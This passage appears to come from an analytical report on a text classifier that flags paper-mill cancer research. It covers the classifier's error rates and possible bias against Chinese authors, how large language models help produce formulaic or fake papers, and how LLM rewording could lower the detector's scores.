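Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.0987 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.96 − 1), or about 7%, with the specificity from the internal test, and (0.0987 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.99 − 1), or about 10%, with the specificity from the external test.

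The 7% estimate means about 187,000 mill papers in the collection. The classifier would have caught 163,000 of them and wrongly flagged 98,000 genuine papers, so 62% of the papers it flagged would be mill papers (its predictive value). The 10% estimate means about 273,000 mill papers, with about 24,000 genuine papers wrongly flagged and a predictive value of 91%.

So a headline like EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake* could be roughly right, but only if false alarms and missed papers happen to cancel out. The article itself says that a flagged paper is not automatically fraudulent. A photo caption in Mathur's (2026) *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide* is harder to defend, because it describes nearly one in ten papers as "flagged as fake" when the classifier has no "fake" category.

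The correction depends heavily on specificity. If specificity on ordinary cancer papers were 92.5%, the same 9.87% flag rate would imply a prevalence of 3%, in line with Day's estimate. At 90%, false alarms alone could account for every flagged paper. Sensitivity matters less, and an error in it would probably raise the estimate. If the classifier catches only 72% of mill papers instead of 87%, the two estimates rise from 7% and 10% to about 9% and 12%.

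Papers from the early 2000s provide one outside check on the false-alarm rate. The classifier flagged about 1% of them, so even if all the flagged papers were genuine, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 1%. That limit applies only to papers from that period. The term "microRNA" dates from 2001, and few Chinese hospitals were publishing gene studies in English at the time. A genuine 2021 paper about a microRNA in stomach cancer has far more in common with the retracted papers than anything published in 2001 did. Scancar and colleagues add that their training examples mostly date from 2013 to 2023, which might by itself keep the early figures low.

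The classifier flagged 2% of American papers, so its false-alarm rate on genuine American papers can't be much more than 2%, and the 4% rate from the internal test can't apply everywhere. If the false-alarm rate for American papers is 1%, about half of the flagged ones are false alarms, and a flag on an American paper is much weaker evidence than the overall predictive value suggests. The flagged share of Chinese papers is so high that the result for China depends on how often the classifier flags genuine Chinese papers.

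### Whether the classifier detects Chinese English

Scancar and colleagues used Chinese and Taiwanese controls to reduce the risk that the classifier would simply react to the English of Chinese scientists. They give two reasons for thinking that it does not. First, it wrongly flagged only 39 of the 3,375 controls in the two tests. Second, 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47% of all papers in the tests. They reason that a classifier that simply flagged Chinese writing would not miss so many Chinese papers.

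The comparison between 90% and 47% doesn't support that conclusion, because the 47% covers all the test papers, and half of those were controls, few of which came from China. The two tests had 6,745 papers, of which about 3,170 (47%) were Chinese and 3,370 came from mills. Unless Chinese papers were much more common among the controls than the team's description suggests, at least nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. About nine in ten of the missed mill papers would then be Chinese even if the classifier were unbiased.

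Counting missed fakes also doesn't show whether the classifier wrongly flags *genuine* Chinese papers, which is the harm a biased classifier would do. Only the controls can show that, so the low number of false positives is the more relevant of the two reasons. But Chinese institutions supplied only 5% of the controls in the team's original pool, so the internal test had about 13 Chinese controls, all from four of the most selective journals in biology. The external controls came from Nordic institutions and the same four journals. Scancar and colleagues write that they would worry if any country were overrepresented among the false positives, but with so few Chinese controls, the tests could hardly have revealed such a pattern for China.

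The classifier's false-alarm rate fell from 4.4% in the internal test to 0.9% in the external one, which is concerning because detectors usually do slightly worse on new material. At the external rate, the 275 internal controls would have produced two or three false alarms instead of 12, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. One obvious difference between the sets is that nearly a third of the internal controls came from Taiwan and China, while the external set had no such group.

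If the Nordic and elite-journal controls in the internal test had the same 0.9% false-alarm rate as those in the external test, they would account for about two of the 12 false alarms. The other ten would have come from the 88 or so Taiwanese and Chinese controls, a rough false-alarm rate of 12%. Because this estimate is based on only ten papers, the real rate could easily be 6% or 20%. The team also found that the errors in the two tests had similar characteristics, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The main article does not give the false positives by country, because the team considered 39 too few to show a pattern, but a count of how many of the 12 were Taiwanese or Chinese would settle the question.

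A rate near 12% would apply to some of the region's best work, since the Taiwanese controls were among that country's most cited cancer papers. The rate could be higher for an average paper. The next table shows what different rates would mean, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% outside China and a sensitivity of 87% everywhere.

| False-alarm rate on genuine Chinese papers | Mill papers as a share of Chinese cancer papers | Flagged Chinese papers that come from mills | Mill papers as a share of all cancer papers |
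|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 98% | 10% |
| 12% | 32% | 77% | 9% |
| 20% | 24% | 57% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 5% |

The overall estimate holds up fairly well. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged three in ten honest Chinese papers, about 5% of the cancer literature would still come from mills. The chance that an individual Chinese author's flagged paper came from a mill changes most, falling from near certainty in the top row to one in four in the bottom row.

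Some of the screening results count against the strongest form of the criticism, that the classifier detects only Chinese English. It left 64% of Chinese cancer papers unflagged, almost 320,000. It also flagged between 13% and 20% of papers from Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia, where authors have different first languages. If nationality alone determined the score, about 36% of papers would be flagged at a publisher with only Chinese authors. Four publishers exceeded 36%, and Verduci Editore's share was nearly double that.

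### Whether it detects routine laboratory work

A stronger objection is that the classifier may be recognising short, formulaic studies of one gene in one cancer, which mills produce in bulk but honest laboratories also write. This would explain why it flags more than 10% of papers in cancer biology and under 2% in epidemiology. It would also fit the high figures for Iran and Egypt, if laboratories there do more of this inexpensive work. But these figures are equally consistent with mills concentrating on the subjects that are easiest to fake.

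Journal quality seems to be a smaller part of the explanation. If the classifier mostly reacted to the difference between an abstract in *Cell* and one in an ordinary journal, it should flag far fewer papers in top-ranked journals. In 2022 it flagged 11.7% of papers in the top 10% of journals, compared with about 16% across all journals. But this is a limited test, because an impact factor of around 7 was enough to get into that top group in 2021. Many journals at that level publish single-gene studies, and *Cell* is far more selective than most of them.

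An honest doctor at a provincial Chinese hospital might silence a gene in two stomach cancer cell lines, find that the cells grow more slowly, and write up the result in English using phrases borrowed from other papers. This is normal for anyone writing in a second language, and the papers nearest to hand are other studies of genes in stomach cancer. The classifier flags more than a fifth of all stomach cancer papers as resembling mill products, so the doctor may well have learned the standard sentences from fakes.

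Scancar and colleagues list several possible reasons for a flag, including original work that was inspired by mill papers and original work that mills later copied. A flag can also result from another kind of misconduct or from a mistake by the model. An editor can't tell from the score which of these applies.

The classifier's 99% specificity was measured on Nordic and elite papers. The figure is correct for those papers, but none of them resembled the doctor's, so it is almost no help in estimating how often the classifier would wrongly flag papers like that one.

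Ordinary Chinese papers would make a fairer test, but only if someone first verified that they were genuine. The team suggests that future work could check a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand. One way would be to find laboratories willing to show their original data, including negative results and raw images, and run the classifier on the papers based on those data. A few hundred such papers would considerably narrow the range in the last table. With 300, for example, researchers could easily tell a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 20%.

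### Evidence from citations

In a follow-up study, Barnett and colleagues ran the classifier on 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact journals on the molecular biology of cancer. It flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%, according to a report in the newspaper China Science Daily (许, 2026, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*). *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers.

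The team then compared how often flagged and unflagged papers were cited. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations in the one to three years after publication, but had fewer readers and online visits. Most of their citations went to and came from other flagged papers. The difference in citations was largest in the first few years. Impact factors count citations from roughly that period, so bought citations are most valuable to a journal then. Barnett interprets the pattern to mean that customers who buy a mill's paper also get a supply of citations.

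The extra citations to flagged papers are some of the best evidence that the classifier detects more than a writing style, because clumsy or formulaic English would not normally attract citations. All the papers came from high-impact journals, so large differences in journal prestige can't explain much of the gap.

Part of the pattern could still have an innocent cause. Laboratories working on the same few microRNAs would cite each other, and papers on a fashionable subject are cited quickly. If the classifier flags papers because of their subject, the flagged papers would form a cluster with high citation counts even if they were all genuine. The low readership is harder to explain this way, since papers on a fashionable subject should have more readers. QUT's *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026) appropriately describes the citation manipulation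 as "likely".

According to 许, Day pointed to earlier findings that BERT sometimes mistakes genuine papers for fakes, and said it was unclear whether this had affected the new results. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers may well be real research, but that this would not change the overall trends in such a large sample.

Barnett is right if the false alarms are a random mixture of genuine papers. They would have ordinary citation counts and pull down the flagged group's average, so the real difference between mill papers and genuine ones would be larger than the team measured. But a large sample protects only against chance. If the classifier consistently flags genuine papers from one active area of cancer research where people cite each other a lot, adding more papers would not correct the error. Comparing flagged and unflagged papers on the same molecule, from the same country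 and year, would address most of this problem.

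## How large language models are used to produce fake papers

The number of retracted papers used to train the QUT classifier peaks in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year, so people using templates, without a large language model (LLM), probably wrote most of the classifier's examples of paper-mill work. LLMs have since made several steps in producing a paper easier, especially the writing. Formulaic papers and invented references have increased over the same period, but most of the evidence comes from outside cancer research, and almost none of it shows directly that a paper mill used an LLM.

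### Invented, mass-produced and polished papers

News reports about AI and research fraud often merge three kinds of paper:

- Invented studies report experiments or patients that never existed, like many of the gene-knockdown papers in cancer research.
- Mass-produced analyses use real data, usually from a public database, and often a suitable statistical method. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, argue that such papers still fill the literature with misleading results and false discoveries.
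- Polished papers report honest work by authors who used an LLM to improve their English.

An LLM can write the text of all three kinds of paper, so signs of LLM use don't show which kind a paper is. They also don't show who produced it, since a researcher can invent a study or mass-produce analyses without buying anything from a mill.

### Choosing a topic

Topics were already easy to find before LLMs existed, for survey data as well as for genes. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes how a group could build a matrix of the variables in a public database and look for correlations without any hypothesis. The best-studied target is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from a sample of the US population. The latest release had more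 than 700 variables, enough for about 245,000 pairs.

An LLM can supply a reason for studying a particular pair, such as a blood marker and kidney disease, by summarising the literature on each and drafting a paragraph on why the two might be linked. Someone who knows little about either can use this to write an introduction that looks informed. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, call this "epistemic trespassing" when the researcher means well. They describe it as a risk but did not measure how often it happens.

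### Inventing or downloading the data

Data were already easy to fabricate, but *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, written by an editor-in-chief, warns that AI trained on open repositories can now generate whole datasets that look statistically normal but match no experiment. This warning is about what the technology can do and is not evidence that paper mills are using it this way.

Mass-produced analyses do not require fabricated data. Anyone can download real health survey data from NHANES, and free software packages extract and combine it automatically. An LLM can write the rest of the code, so the author needs little training in statistics.

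Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, counted the papers that this kind of work produces. They searched for titles containing "NHANES" and words such as "association", and kept the papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341 published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. Only 25 appeared from 2014 to 2020. The yearly count rose to 11 in 2021, 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

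The abstract describes this as an explosion of "AI-assisted productivity", but the counts only partly fit that explanation. The number of papers tripled between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected more than a handful of them, and grew at a similar pace afterwards. LLMs may have helped to sustain the growth, but something else started it. One possible cause is the software packages, several of which are older than ChatGPT. Another is a change in who was writing the papers. Authors in China led 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 and 292 of the 316 after that.

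The findings can be unreliable even when the data are real. If researchers test many unrelated variables against depression, about one in 20 will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor, such as blood cadmium or muscle mass. After they adjusted for 28 tests rather than one, only 13 of the links remained significant. That adjustment does not account for any links that researchers tested but did not publish.

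The team did not attribute any of the 341 papers to a mill, and it mentions LLM-written text only as a possibility.

### Did cancer databases see the same surge?

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026), Spick, Onoja and colleagues, including Jennifer Byrne, extended the search to 36 health and biomedical databases. For each database, they used annual paper counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast counts for the next three years, then compared the forecasts with the actual counts.

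Nine databases, including NHANES, the UK Biobank and the US register of suspected drug side effects, were each used in far more papers in 2025 than forecast from the earlier trend. The total was 23,005 papers, about 11,600 more than expected, and their titles had become increasingly formulaic.

None of the nine databases is dedicated to cancer, but some cover it among other diseases, so the surge may include cancer papers that the study did not count separately. The number of papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, fell by about 20% between 2022 and 2025. The number using SEER, the US cancer registry programme, rose by about 10%, and the number using the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia fell by about 40%.

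This is evidence against a recent boom in mass-produced analyses of cancer databases, but it doesn't rule out that paper mills use those databases. The method detects a break from the trend up to 2022, so it would miss a database that mills were already using heavily by then. It also can't detect invented laboratory studies, which don't need a database.

LLMs are unlikely to be the whole cause of the surges, which came in different years. The number of NHANES papers broke from its trend in 2023, the number on drug side effects accelerated in 2024, and two other databases saw their largest jump in 2025. Authors in China accounted for most of the growth in the first two groups, so differences between countries in access to LLMs would not easily explain why those groups surged in different years. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered the databases at different times. They add that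 outsiders can hardly tell organised production by mills from many individuals using LLMs separately, and that a database can also attract more papers for good reasons, such as the release of new data.

### Writing the text

LLMs cut paper mills' costs most obviously in producing text. A mill that sells the same study twice needs two versions that a plagiarism checker won't match. Synonym software could create them only by introducing nonsense phrases like "bosom peril", whereas an LLM can reword a whole paper in normal scientific English.

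Maupin and colleagues looked for papers that repeat each other in substance. They started with 15,597 PubMed records that mentioned NHANES between January 2021 and July 2025, used lists of 217 predictors and 162 outcomes to find titles on the same predictor and outcome, then read the titles and abstracts. They called papers redundant if they studied the same pair in the same population with only small differences, such as a slightly different age range. They found 411 redundant papers on 156 pairs. For example, six teams reported on the same dietary score and chronic kidney disease within a year.

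The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of NHANES papers overall only doubled. Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation for the surge except contract cheating, in which one hidden producer sells similar papers to different customers.

Coincidence may explain more of the 17-fold rise in matching papers than Maupin and colleagues allow. If authors pick pairs of variables from the same list, the number of accidental matches grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. Suchak and colleagues' count of single-predictor papers rose nearly sixfold from 2022 to 2024, which by itself could multiply accidental matches by about 33, so the 17-fold rise does not require copying. Many of the matching papers were submitted at nearly the same time, which would fit either a mill selling variations or separate groups rushing to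 use a newly fashionable health score. Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from manuscripts alone whether a mill was involved or individuals were using LLMs outside their expertise.

They also tested whether LLM rewriting gets past a plagiarism checker. Three of the authors each used an LLM (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) to turn published NHANES papers into a "new" manuscript. They altered the numbers without running a new analysis, so the results were fabricated. They then submitted the three manuscripts to iThenticate, a program that many publishers use to compare a text with earlier publications.

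| Topic of the test manuscript | Total overlap with earlier texts | Largest overlap with one source |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-health score and gum disease | 26% | 5% |
| Body shape and infertility | 19% | 4% |
| Dietary score and kidney disease | 14% | 2% |

Publisher guidance treats an overlap of 1% to 5% with any one source as generally harmless, so none of the three would have raised an automatic warning. Each took about two hours to make, much of it spent correcting the LLM's mistakes. Newer models would probably need less correction.

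Three manuscripts are enough to show that this can work, but too few to show how often. The team did not test versions that a person had reworded, so the experiment doesn't show how much better an LLM is than a patient human writer. The team also tested the manuscripts only against software, and Maupin and colleagues do not suggest that they would have got past an editor or peer reviewers at a responsible journal.

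An editor writing in Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* received several reworked versions of a single paper. The editor suspected that somebody was using them to test an AI program, but admits having no proof.

Honest authors also write faster with LLMs. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, a review of retracted studies on cancer radiotherapy, reports that researchers who adopt LLM writing tools post 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the field, with the largest gains among people whose first language is not English. Those figures cover scientific publishing in general, but they suggest that cancer journals will also receive more honest submissions, including from countries where paper mills have many customers.

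### Filling the reference list

An LLM without a search tool writes a reference the same way it writes any other text, so it can combine a real researcher's name and a suitable journal with a title that nobody has published. Others can check an invented reference, unlike odd phrasing.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, for fabricated references. They reported the results in a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, their program looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with what the paper cited. If the two did not match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated only if the title appeared in none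 of them. The program checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

News coverage of the audit uses two different rates, which are easy to confuse:

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |

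The rise from 4 to 57 is in the number of fake references per 10,000 papers. One paper can contain many, and about 36 papers in 10,000 had at least one. Over the whole period, roughly one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated.

Someone who checked a sample of the program's findings would agree with about 91% of them, but the team did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed. Practical Neurology lists this as a limitation of the audit, along with the exclusion of references that lacked identifiers. These make up more than a fifth of the total, and an invented reference may well have no working identifier.

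A second audit suggests the true number is much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before LLMs. In PubMed Central, the excess reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate at the end of 2025 works out at about 0.013%, roughly a twentieth as high. Zhao's team included references without identifiers, but its figure is an estimate for the whole collection and does not show which references are fake.

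Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes the timing to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That delay seems too short to explain it, since papers written with ChatGPT in early 2023 should have come out by the end of that year. Zhao and colleagues also saw the rise in preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal. They suggest instead that AI search and research assistants, which arrived later, led more authors to take references from an LLM.

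### Are the invented references a sign of paper mills?

Most papers with fabricated references don't look like mill products. In the Lancet audit, 91% had only one or two, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many "are likely honest mistakes" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues likewise found the fakes spread thinly over many papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of PubMed Central papers in which at least half the references failed to match rose by only 0.018 percentage points. If mills were publishing large numbers of papers with wholly LLM-written reference lists, that share should have risen more. But a mill could avoid fabricated references by copying its reference lists from real papers.

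An honest author can end up with a fake reference, as Topaz did. In an interview in 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Topaz describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking all the references. A journal editor still found a nonexistent reference that the chatbot had added.

CIDRAP reports that the same two authors were at the core of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz's team considers this consistent with a mill. The worst example from a cancer journal was a paper on surgery to redirect the flow of urine, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. The fake references named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow topic. This strongly suggests that an LLM was used, but a careless author could have used one as easily as a mill could.

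Topaz also told Retraction Watch that the fake references are concentrated in large open-access journals, where mill activity also tends to cluster. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because poor checking would let through both mill papers and honest authors' mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and notes that neither establishes what caused any individual fake reference.

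### Submitting the manuscript

At submission, an LLM can draft the cover letter, complete the journal's forms and answer reviewers. This weakens checks that rely on authors explaining their work. The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors who use open databases to explain five aspects of their analysis, but *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) warns that an LLM can write those explanations too.

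Peer review does not reliably catch an LLM's errors. Zhao and colleagues compared the preprint and published versions of 2,241 biology papers whose preprints had unmatched references, and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A mill therefore has little reason to spend money on checking references.

Mills pay for editors who will accept their papers, which an LLM cannot supply. In 2025, a company approached Csaba Szabo, a professor of pharmacology in Switzerland, who played along and published the conversation. Szabo (2025) recounts in *A Sting Inside a Papermill* that the company wanted help with papers for clients with weak English. It quoted about $4,000 to $5,000 for writing a paper and getting it published in a mid-ranking journal. It then sent him a finished manuscript on a non-coding RNA in stomach cancer and offered him $1,000 if he got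 it accepted.

The difference between those offers suggests that the company did not yet think a chatbot could write a publishable manuscript almost for free. Screenshots of its payments also showed sums of $1,500, apparently for whole articles, and $50, which Szabo thinks were for figures. This is one company's sales talk, and it doesn't reveal how the stomach cancer manuscript was written. But it shows that a mill was still looking for human writers more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

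### Direct evidence that mills use LLMs

*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* states that mills once employed people with PhDs to prepare their articles, which "are now also simply written by AI". This is the informed opinion of an editor-in-chief, who sees many suspect submissions, but the article offers it as background, not as a finding. One would also expect mills to use LLMs, since doing so would save them money.

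Advertisements are a more direct source on the trade, but they don't reveal who or what wrote the manuscripts. *BuyTheBy* (2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, taken from their websites and the messaging app Telegram. The listings give details such as the article's topic, the author positions for sale and their prices. The prices are dated, so researchers could check whether they fell after 2022. A fall would suggest that papers had become cheaper to produce, but much of the price is for acceptance by a journal, which LLMs have not made cheaper.

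If investigators could link an advertisement to a published paper, they could examine a text that they know a mill sold. But Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, explained in Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* that mills often change the title and the target journal.

Retraction notices could provide stronger evidence if authors admitted how they got their manuscripts. For one of the TPD52L2 papers, the authors told the journal that they had outsourced the experiments. Such admissions will come slowly for papers written with LLMs. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

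## What happens to a template detector when the wording changes

Retractions are slow, so a detector trained on retracted papers learns from work the mills did some time ago. In Bless and colleagues' data, half of the retractions came more than 475 days after publication, and one in five took longer than 3.6 years. If mills now use large language models (LLMs) to write their abstracts, they may have dropped the phrases the QUT classifier is tuned to, and it will probably catch a smaller share of new papers than the 87% it caught in its tests. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the difference, and the screening results in the BMJ study are compatible with a large drop, a small one or none.

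### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change in the material a detector screens after training, which can make its measured accuracy out of date. In QUT's press release, Adrian Barnett calls the classifier "a scientific spam filter", and spam filters have the same weakness. A filter trained on emails about cheap pills will do badly when spammers switch to fake parcel notices.

The BERT classifier's parameters stay fixed after training, so it scores a 2026 abstract exactly as it would have scored a 2019 one. It also returns a score when a sentence resembles nothing in the training set, without any indication that the score has little basis.

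The team's external test included only a mild shift in wording. Most papers on both the sleuths' list and the retraction list came out before mills could have used ChatGPT, so the matching sensitivity of 87% is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on LLM-written text.

The wording of honest papers is changing too. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites an estimate that LLMs had altered at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The doctor at a provincial Chinese hospital described earlier borrows stock phrases from other stomach cancer papers. If the doctor asks an LLM to improve the English, many of those phrases will disappear, and the paper's score will probably fall. LLMs could therefore make the classifier miss more fake papers and wrongly flag fewer genuine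 ones.

### The invented abstract, rewritten

The invented abstract about the gene ZKT4 had an average score of 0.78 over its title and eight sentences. Suppose the mill now asks an LLM to restate the same claims in new words. The next table shows the title and three of the sentences before and after the change. The other five sentences keep their old scores, and all the scores are again illustrative.

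| | Template wording | Score | New wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Knockdown of ZKT4 inhibits the proliferation and invasion of gastric cancer cells through the AKT pathway | 0.97 | Gastric cancer cells rely on ZKT4 to sustain AKT signalling and invasive growth | 0.70 |
| 2 | However, the role of ZKT4 in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.88 | No study has asked whether gastric tumours need ZKT4. | 0.45 |
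| 5 | Knockdown of ZKT4 inhibited proliferation, migration and invasion. | 0.96 | Cells that lost ZKT4 divided more slowly, and fewer of them crossed a membrane. | 0.60 |
| 8 | ZKT4 may be a novel therapeutic target in gastric cancer. | 0.92 | Animal studies will have to show whether blocking ZKT4 slows tumour growth. | 0.40 |

The total falls from 7.00 to 5.42, and the average from 0.78 to 0.60. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.70, the classifier would flag the old version but not the new one, although the experiment is equally fictional in both.

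The mill would have needed to reword only two of the four sentences, because changing sentences 2 and 8 would bring the average down to 0.67.

A mill could also lower the average score by keeping every template sentence and adding new ones. An LLM can invent awkward details on request, like the five excluded patients in sentence 6, which scored only 0.21. Two more sentences with that score would also lower the average to 0.67.

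Real scores might move much less than these, or even rise. Only running the model would show whether a polished sentence scores low because it reads like the professionally edited *Cell* abstracts among the controls, or stays high because it still mentions a knockdown in gastric cancer.

### What a rewrite leaves in place

A paper about silencing ZKT4 in stomach cancer has to name the gene, the disease and the tests, whoever writes it. If the classifier gets much of its score from those words, it should still flag many rewritten papers.

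However, honest laboratories that study genes in stomach cancer use the same words. The more a classifier relies on subject matter rather than stock phrases, the better it will withstand rewriting, but the more routine, genuine studies it will flag. The BMJ study does not show how much the QUT classifier relies on each, so its robustness to LLM rewriting and its fairness to honest laboratories remain open questions.

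The order of the claims would often stay the same as well. Many abstracts of this kind begin with how common the cancer is and end with a possible treatment, and an LLM that paraphrases sentence by sentence keeps that order. The QUT classifier can't use it, because it would give the same score if someone shuffled the sentences. The team tried a version that took order into account and found no improvement, but the wording of the papers they tested was already a strong signal. Order might help more when the wording is a weaker signal.

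A classifier that works on one sentence at a time also misses most of the signal from repetition. Bless and colleagues divided the number of different nouns in a text by the total number of nouns, so a lower figure means more repetition. Over whole documents, the average was 0.57 for retracted papers and 0.68 for the comparison papers. Within single sentences, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.92 and 0.95.

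Stock study designs remain useful for detection only while the mill keeps selling the same kind of study. The old phrases are the easiest signal to lose. Bless and colleagues found that retracted computer science papers overused "becoming more and more", and that those in the physical sciences overused "vigorously" and "organically". Asking a generative AI model to improve the English would remove most of these.

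Fabricated data described in ordinary prose would remain, and Bless and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard to detect from text. They trained separate classifiers for different retraction reasons. The best one for paper mills had an F1 score of 0.93, while the best one for falsified or fabricated data reached only 0.80. Half the papers in their test sets were retracted, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67. Bless and colleagues suggest that falsification often happens in the results themselves and leaves no trace in the wording.

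### The dip after 2022

The number of flagged cancer papers grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022, then declined slightly in 2023 and 2024. The share of cancer papers that were flagged also peaked in 2022, at just over 16%.

Almost all of the rise in the rate of flagged papers came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, with one month left in the peak year. Future Campus' *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research* therefore gets the order of events wrong when it says the rate has been "rising massively" since LLMs became easily accessible.

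Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the levelling-off. Publishers and researchers may be having some success against paper mills, the mills may have moved to new templates after the rise of AI, or PubMed may not yet list all the papers from the latest years.

Late indexing can explain a dip in the number of flagged papers more easily than a dip in their share. If PubMed was missing a random tenth of the papers from 2024, the flagged papers and the total would both shrink by a tenth, leaving the share unchanged. The share would fall only if the missing papers were more likely than the rest to be flagged, for instance because journals popular with mills send their records late. The team downloaded PubMed in March 2025, so even the last papers of 2023 had had more than a year to be indexed.

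Publishers became more active against paper mills. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that journals retracted 6,782 papers in 2023 because of links to paper mills, up from 246 in 2020. Retractions do not directly lower the curve, because PubMed usually keeps the abstract of a retracted paper, as it did for all but 68 of the team's examples. Publishers' efforts would lower the curve only if they stopped new papers, as happened when Wiley closed 19 journals.

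The timing makes it somewhat less likely that new AI-era templates caused the dip in 2023. Journals take months to publish a paper, so many of that year's papers were already written when ChatGPT appeared. This objection is weak by 2024. Mills could also have changed their templates without AI, perhaps because the mass retractions had exposed the old ones, and the classifier would have missed papers based on those new templates too.

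The flagged share would also fall if honest authors used LLMs to tidy up phrases that used to trigger false alarms, even if the mills changed nothing. Suppose that in 2022 specificity was 96% and about 14.5% of cancer papers came from mills, which also gives a flagged share of 16%. If better English then halved the false-alarm rate from 4% to 2%, the flagged share would drop to 14.3%.

Alternatively, the classifier may have partly learned the scientific fashions of a period. The retracted papers in the training pool peak in 2022, and the main BMJ article describes no matching of the controls by year. If the controls are spread more evenly over time, the classifier could have learned to treat words that were popular around 2020 as signs of a mill. It would then flag papers less often as fashions changed, even if the mills changed nothing. Bless and colleagues avoided this problem by matching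 their comparison papers by year and field.

### Why the flagged share can't settle the question

The equation used earlier to correct the 9.87% also applies to a single year. It relates the share of papers flagged to prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, but the screening measures only the flagged share. The tests estimate sensitivity and specificity for the test papers, not for papers from 2023 or 2024. The cases below are hypothetical, and all assume a specificity of 99%.

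| What the mills do | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, similar to 2022 | 17.4% | 87% | 16.0% |
| Publish as much as before, with new wording | 17.4% | 60% | 11.3% |
| Publish less, with the old wording | 12.0% | 87% | 11.3% |
| Publish more, with new wording | 25.4% | 60% | 16.0% |

At the starting point, the flagged share is 0.174 × 0.87 + 0.826 × 0.01, or 0.160. If sensitivity falls to 60% and nothing else changes, it drops to 0.174 × 0.60 + 0.826 × 0.01, or 0.113. The same drop would occur if sensitivity stayed at 87% and the mills lost nearly a third of their share of the literature. An editor who knew only the flagged share could therefore conclude that fraud had declined when the detector had become less sensitive.

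The last row is more worrying, because the mills' share of the literature grows by almost half while a fall in the detector's sensitivity keeps the curve flat.

The flagged share dipped only slightly. With prevalence fixed at 17.4%, each percentage point lost from that share corresponds to a loss of about six points in sensitivity. Sensitivity therefore can't have collapsed by 2024 unless prevalence rose at the same time or false alarms became more common. The simplest explanation is that most mills were still selling papers with something like the old wording. That would fit with the company that approached Csaba Szabo in 2025, which was still looking for human writers. But LLMs also make papers cheaper to produce, so a rise in prevalence is quite plausible.

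None of this evidence covers the models now in use, because the collection ends in 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to 许, Barnett's follow-up study on citations used the same classifier on papers from 2012 to 2023, so it does not extend the evidence to those models.

### Trends in the language of retracted papers

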